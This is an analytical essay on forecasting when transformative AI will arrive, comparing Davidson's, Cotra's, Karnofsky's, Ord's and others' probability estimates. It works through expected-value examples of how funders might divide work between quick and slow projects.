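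The research organisation Epoch AI published an explanation of the method, which also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*. A commenter there called the prior "useless", arguing that there is no clear-cut "first trial" and no sensible probability to give it. Nobody in 1956 made a single attempt that might have produced AGI, but f can also stand for a claim about a longer period. Setting f at 1/300 means giving a century of serious effort a 25% chance of success, and people can argue about that without believing in a first trial.

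The method's insensitivity to the exact target is harder to defend. Davidson admitted that his comparisons might give much the same f for a slightly easier or harder kind of AI. But AI researchers gave very different answers about machines that do every task and machines that do every occupation, so a method that barely distinguishes such targets can't settle whether the chance is 4% or 10%.

### The return of the median

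Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had taken nearly the opposite approach in her 2020 draft, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, which relied on a detailed picture of how someone might build transformative AI. She explained it in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast.

Cotra began with an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. She guessed that a transformative system would need to be about ten times as large, since human designs are often less efficient than evolution's. She then estimated how much computation training it would take and when someone could afford it. She thought earlier forecasts based on brain-equivalent hardware had underestimated the computation needed to find the right program to run on it. The possible values for this computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, and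 her method produced a probability distribution over arrival dates, including a median.

Cotra told Filan that the year 2036 was a little arbitrary. But she said Open Philanthropy's biggest decisions depended on whether there was a convincing case that the chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years was in the "tens of percent". If there was, it would put more money into AI and could direct that money to the institutions and methods likely to matter. If transformative AI was at least 40 years away, it would do better to support slower work, such as educating high-school students whose influence would come later.

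She also said that before she did the work, Open Philanthropy had suspected the chance was at least 10% and had been acting on that assumption. Davidson and Cotra were both Karnofsky's colleagues, so their reports don't independently confirm his estimate. But they published their assumptions, and outside experts reviewed them, so their reasoning is much easier to criticise than the reasoning in the private conversations of 2016.

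In 2021, Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, set out these forecasts side by side and gave his own.

| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Davidson's prior | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | over 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

Grace and colleagues ran this edition of the survey. Karnofsky acknowledged that no expert consensus supported at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He thought people should act anyway, because no established field studied the question and one could take decades to develop.

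Five years after giving only a minimum probability, Karnofsky gave a median date of about 2060, which is compatible with the earlier statement but more informative. If his figure for 2036 was close to 10%, he put about 40% of the probability in the 24 years after it. The yearly chance would then be about 0.7% before 2036, about 2.4% from then until 2060, and about 1% for the rest of the century. A funder who looked only at the window ending in 2036 would miss the period Karnofsky thought most likely.

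Forecasts that agree closely about 2036 can disagree greatly about later years. Davidson's and Cotra's forecasts are both near 10% in 2036, but Cotra's median is at least 45 years earlier than Davidson's. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), Davidson's central distribution reaches 10% in about 2044 and doesn't reach 50% until after 2100.

### Testing a minimum probability

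A 10% estimate of the probability of transformative AI by 2036 would lose much less credibility if it didn't arrive than a 1% estimate would if it did. If 2036 ends without transformative AI, the odds between the two estimates should shift towards 1% by a factor of only 1.1 (99% ÷ 90%), whereas its arrival should shift them towards 10% by a factor of ten.

"At least 10%" is even harder to refute than 10%, since it also allows for 30% or 90%. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. A minimum can't be scored this way because it isn't a single number. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, someone who gave it at least 10% was right, but may still have thought it far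 too unlikely. If it doesn't arrive, they can say that the chance was only 10%.

One way to test such claims is to collect many of them. If someone gives each of thirty independent events at least a 10% chance and none of them happens, they were either badly wrong or very unlucky. Had their estimates been right, the probability of this result would have been at most about 4% (0.9^30). Thirty forecasts about AI wouldn't work as a test, because they aren't independent and one obstacle could delay them all.

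Davidson suggested testing his method by listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and checking how well the method would have predicted them. This would be quicker than waiting twenty years to score new forecasts. The list would have to come from documents of the time, since people remember the predictions that came true. A good result would support the method in general, though AGI might still be unlike anything on the list.

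People can also check the inputs well before 2036. Davidson's central estimate assumes that AI research will grow by 11% a year and that the largest training run will cost $1 billion in 2036. If spending reaches that level by 2026, the part of his estimate based on computing power is too low. Accurate forecasts of spending and staff would not test f, because nobody can observe how hard AGI should have looked in 1956.

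## Toby Ord's 2026 case for planning with the whole distribution

In 2014 Ord used median dates from an expert survey to judge when most of the risk from AI would arise. By March 2026 he thought a single date was a poor guide to planning. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought, he said people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates and make plans that account for the whole range. He rejected both "short timelines", on which transformative AI is a few years away, and "long timelines", on which it is decades away.

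Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this definition because he wanted to know the date by which work on AI has to produce results. His median arrival date is 2038. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance that it comes sooner and a 10% chance that it comes later or never.

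### Why Ord wants a wide distribution

Ord's first reason is that well-informed people have disagreed about AI for a long time. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that when two experts disagree, each has the better picture about half the time. Economists and psychologists also know things about work and intelligence that AI researchers don't. Someone with a narrow range of dates has to treat many of these people as almost certainly wrong.

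Suppose one forecaster's 80% interval is 5 to 10 years and another's is 30 to 50 years. A person who trusts them equally should have an 80% interval of about 6 to 46 years, which is much wider than either forecaster's.

Ord's second reason is that most forecasters are very uncertain. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. In March 2026 Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagined a policymaker hearing this and replying that Kokotajlo had no idea whether it would happen next year or six presidential terms from now. Ord thought this was a better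 summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

These two reasons overlap. If Kokotajlo widened his distribution because other experts disagreed with him, someone who averages it with theirs counts the disagreement twice. Wiblin also suspected that the AI Futures Project had modelled fast scenarios in much more detail than slow ones. If so, the project's later dates might be a rough allowance for being wrong, which would make them weak evidence about how long AI could take. Ord's first reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on how carefully each forecaster thought about late arrival.

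### Why the 10% threshold no longer divides the camps

Ord cites an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner on how the meanings of "short timelines" and "long timelines" have changed. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines typically expected advanced AI in 10 to 20 years and wanted to start preparing because preparation might take that long. People with long timelines saw no sign that advanced AI would come within 30 years. Many people now said to have long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

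In 2016, Karnofsky's forecast of "at least 10% within twenty years" set him apart from many sceptics, but it divides far fewer people now. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, had two relevant questions open in July. Scott Alexander gave his own distribution in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

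| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; median of 2050 if it comes before 2100 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world and doubles the rate of progress | 10% within 3 years, 50% by 2038, 90% within 100 years |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
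| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | 50% by October 2032 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | 50% by August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo (March 2026) | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2030, 90% some time after 2050 |

The institute's experts expect the latest arrival of all these forecasters. They gave no probability for the next twenty years, but their answers imply a rough one. They put the chance of arrival before 2100 at 80%, with half of that by 2050, which gives a 40% chance by 2050. A constant yearly chance of about 2.1% fits both numbers and implies a 35% chance within twenty years. If the dates instead follow a bell curve around 2050 as narrow as Clara's, the chance is about 28%. Both figures combine median answers to separate questions, so individual experts may still be below 10%. But the typical expert on this panel now seems to give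 transformative AI, or something close to it, about three times the probability that Karnofsky needed in 2016.

With the constant yearly chance, the panel's forecast also reaches 10% in about five years. Even well-known opponents in the debate now give chances above 10% for short periods. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduced a conversation that November between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, long a prominent advocate of later dates. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that either probability was high enough for society to need a serious plan.

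A measure that becomes worthwhile at a 10% probability should therefore appeal to both of them, but one that requires 40%, such as an expensive emergency programme useful only before 2029, should appeal only to Kokotajlo.

### What the forecasts are about

These forecasters are predicting different things, so their forecasts are harder to compare than they look in the table. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart because the questions set different requirements for general AI. Alexander separates what AI can do from what it does. He gives a 50% chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them in less than ten years. Ord's target includes an effect on the world, so his forecast would include some of the delay Alexander describes, but the institute's would not.

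Ord also thinks forecasters often predict when people could build advanced AI if they chose to, rather than when they will. He considers it credible that governments will agree to ban the most powerful systems, and gives at least a 10% chance that this or a similar choice keeps AGI from arriving by 2040. A forecast that ignores such choices is conditional, but it often doesn't state the condition, as the surveys did when they asked researchers to assume no serious disruption to science. If a treaty then stops development, the forecaster can still say that AI would have arrived on time without it.

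Wiblin preferred to know when AI would be technically possible, because that sets a deadline for deciding whether to build it. Ord replied that this is the wrong date for someone choosing research, who needs to know when AI will arrive. If AI becomes possible in 2035 but a ban delays it until 2045, people have until 2045 to find a safer way of building it, and a researcher who plans for 2035 may wrongly abandon a ten-year project. Ord is right about the researcher, but Wiblin's date is the right one for a diplomat negotiating the ban, who needs to know when AI could arrive without it.

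### How much a slow project loses

Ord thinks that governments and most other institutions give far too little attention to early arrival. He thinks people who already work on the risks from AI hedge heavily against it, but he worries that some may have gone further and planned only for it. In the interview he complained about advice that everyone should do only work that produces results within a year.

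Many valuable kinds of work take longer than that, including founding an organisation, completing a PhD or rising to a senior post in government. Ord's example is writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so a book on AI keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. If the chance of arriving too late is p, the slow project has to be 1/(1 − p) times as good as the quick one to make up for the risk. That is 1.25 times as good when p is 20% and twice as good when p is 50%.

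These factors are small compared with the differences Ord sees between projects. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined in 17 years. He also recalls that about ten years ago he had to ask Allan Dafoe what "AI governance" meant. The field now employs hundreds of people, and several governments want their advice. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time once they allow for transformative AI arriving early.

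Ord's examples show that slow work can grow a great deal, but he picked them after they had succeeded. Most new organisations don't attract 10,000 members, and comparing a typical quick project with a very successful slow one will nearly always favour the slow one. Most of Ord's case for slow work depends on the size of the payoff, which is harder to estimate than the probability of early arrival.

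### Choosing between a quick project and a slow one

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects, and AI has a 25% chance of arriving within 5 years, 40% in years 5 to 20, and 35% later. The quick project is worth 10 whenever AI arrives. The slow one achieves nothing in the first five years but is worth more the longer it has to grow.

| | Within 5 years | Years 5 to 20 | Later | Expected value |
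|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 40% | 35% | |
| Quick project | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Slow project | 0 | 15 | 40 | 20 |

The slow project has twice the expected value (0.4 × 15 + 0.35 × 40 = 20), even though the chance of early arrival is substantial. A funder who knows only that the chance of arrival within twenty years is at least 10% can't tell which project to choose, because that figure doesn't give the chance of arrival within five years or after twenty.

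The choice can change with the forecast. In the July interview, Ord recalled that Kokotajlo had recently moved his dates earlier, to a 10% chance within nine months, 50% within four years and 90% within 14 years. Drawing a smooth curve through those points, and making similar estimates for Ord and the institute's experts, gives roughly these results.

| Forecast | Within 5 years | Years 5 to 20 | Later | Slow project | Quick project |
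|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts | 10% | 25% | 65% | 30 | 10 |
| Ord | 20% | 40% | 40% | 22 | 10 |
| Kokotajlo (July 2026) | 60% | 35% | 5% | 7 | 10 |

All three forecasts give a chance well above 10% within twenty years, but the quick project is better only under Kokotajlo's. The comparison is rough because the forecasts have different targets. The "later" column includes the possibility that AI never arrives. If both projects are worth nothing unless AI arrives before 2100, the experts' figures fall to about 22 and 8, and the slow project is still better.

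The quick project can also have the higher expected value even if the original probabilities stay the same. If it were worth 60 when AI arrives within five years, because few other people would have prepared by then, its expected value would be 22.5 (0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 10). It is better than the slow project whenever it is more than five times as valuable in the early case as in the others. In the Oxford estimates of 2015 and their later revision, work on early arrival had an advantage of 15 and nine times, respectively, though both figures were largely guesswork.

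### Fear of wasted work

Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists 14 mistakes from the interview, including choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than maximise impact. For example, an author whose manuscript is at the printer when transformative AI arrives will feel they wasted more than three years. Ord thinks people imagine this scene vividly and so avoid slow projects, even when those projects have higher expected value.

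The example suggests that the mistake is to consider only one kind of regret. If AI arrives within five years, a funder who chose the slow project will wish they had the 10 from the quick one. If AI arrives after twenty years, a funder who chose the quick project has missed 30. So even someone who wanted only to limit their worst possible regret should choose the slow project. But the larger loss is easier to ignore, because nobody will be able to point to a movement that the funder failed to start.

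Fear of looking foolish can also keep people from preparing for early arrival, as Cotton-Barratt had suspected. Whether people are more afraid to prepare for early or late arrival depends on who is around them. Someone whose colleagues all expect AI within three years may be embarrassed to start a PhD, while a civil servant may be embarrassed to mention AI at all.

### Sharing out the work

Ord doesn't expect each person to prepare for every date. A researcher who can do useful work now should carry on, and someone with an unusually good chance of a senior government post by 2035 should keep working towards it. Funders and career advisers should check that somebody is preparing for each plausible period.

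A funder should divide its money in this way because each further project of the same kind is usually worth less than the one before. If each were as good as the last, a funder with money for ten projects would choose ten slow ones, since the slow project in the example has twice the expected value of the quick one. If each is instead worth half as much as the one before, the slow projects are worth 20, 10 and 5, and the quick ones 10, 5 and 2.5. A funder with money for three should then choose two slow projects and one quick one. People also differ in what they can do well, which is the reason Ord emphasises for mixing projects.

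The right mix also depends on how much the world will have changed by the time transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, the same president and much the same companies will probably be in charge. By 2035, different companies may be leading and AI may have caused high unemployment. American limits on chip exports may have helped China build a stronger chip industry, and China may have invaded Taiwan, where most of the West's advanced chips come from. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote.

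Ord concludes that some people should work on ideas that have no chance today, such as a treaty against superintelligence, because the public may come to demand one. He also advises people not to give up their principles to please whoever is currently in power, and not to make claims that will discredit them if AI takes longer. Anyone associated with the 2027 date already has this problem, because *AI 2027* was meant as an illustration but many news reports presented it as a firm prediction.

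### Whether recent evidence narrows the range

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes how evidence of faster progress had accumulated over the previous six months. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025, was praising them two months later. In the interview, Wiblin told Ord that he could easily believe AGI would take until 2030, and probably 2035, but found it hard to imagine it taking until 2040 or 2045. He said that developers would have at least 10,000 times as much computing power by 2040.

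Ord gave several reasons to keep the later dates. Developers increased their computing power so quickly partly by spending more and by taking over factory capacity that had made phone chips, and neither can go on indefinitely. They have also used most of the books and scientific papers ever published, and each new year adds little. If much larger systems haven't produced transformative AI by 2035, that would suggest something other than size is missing.

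He also thinks people misread the trends. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. That length has grown exponentially. But even a perfect extrapolation wouldn't give a date for transformative AI, because we don't know what task length corresponds to it. Ord used to assume that AI had perhaps one more major test to master, and he now wonders whether there might be ten.

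This is a good reason not to read an exact year off a graph, but fast progress is still evidence for earlier arrival. If nobody knows whether AI has one test left or ten, passing each test twice as fast halves the wait either way, so all the dates move closer, but the latest is still ten times as far away as the earliest. Kokotajlo's forecast changed in roughly this way. His interval ran from about 1 year to 25 in March and, as Ord recalls, from nine months to 14 years by July. Its width fell from 24 years to about 13, but the late end was still almost 19 times as far away as the early end, down from 25 times in March.

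### Greenblatt's case for concentrating on early arrival

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepted much of the essay but thought most people should still concentrate on early arrival. 80,000 Hours put his reasons to Ord: if AI came early, fewer people would have prepared, the danger would be greater, and concrete plans would be easier to make because the world would resemble the present one. Greenblatt also expected such work to remain fairly useful if AI came later. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five.

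Greenblatt's probabilities alone don't make the quick project the better choice. If the other 50% is split into 30% for years 5 to 20 and 20% for later, the slow project is worth 12.5, which still beats the quick one. But the quick project now wins if it is more than one and a half times as valuable in the early case as in the others, where before it had to be more than five times as valuable. At these probabilities, a modest advantage for early work is enough, and Greenblatt lists several such advantages.

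Ord agreed with nearly all of these points and admitted he had focused too much on the chance that slow work would come too late. He replied that Greenblatt's reasons apply to some people more than others. A theorist who specialises in AI safety may have few good ideas for the 2030s, but someone already rising through a government may lose a great deal by switching. He also mentioned Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who is developing a different approach to safe AI. Governments that eventually consider delaying superintelligence may be more willing to do so if Bengio's team has shown that a safer version is possible.

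Greenblatt had written "most people", so the two may have similar views. They mainly disagree about how many people have an unusually good slow option, and neither gave evidence about that.

### Whether a wide interval can excuse any plan

Ord thinks many politicians who hear that AI could arrive in three years or in a hundred would choose the date that suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano may erupt within a year or not for ten, and who carries on as before because some experts expect ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start building barriers to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them. The mayor can't wait for the experts to agree, because they probably won't until the eruption begins.

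This answers a minister who wants to do nothing, but it is less useful to one who has to divide a budget, because the ends of an interval don't show how likely the dates between them are. Someone might share Ord's 80% interval of 3 to 100 years but put the chance of arrival at 60% within five years and 85% within twenty. The slow project would then be worth 9.75 and the quick one 10, whereas on Ord's forecast the slow project is worth more than twice as much. His advice for funders therefore depends on his median of 2038 and his 20% chance within five years at least as much as on the width of his range.
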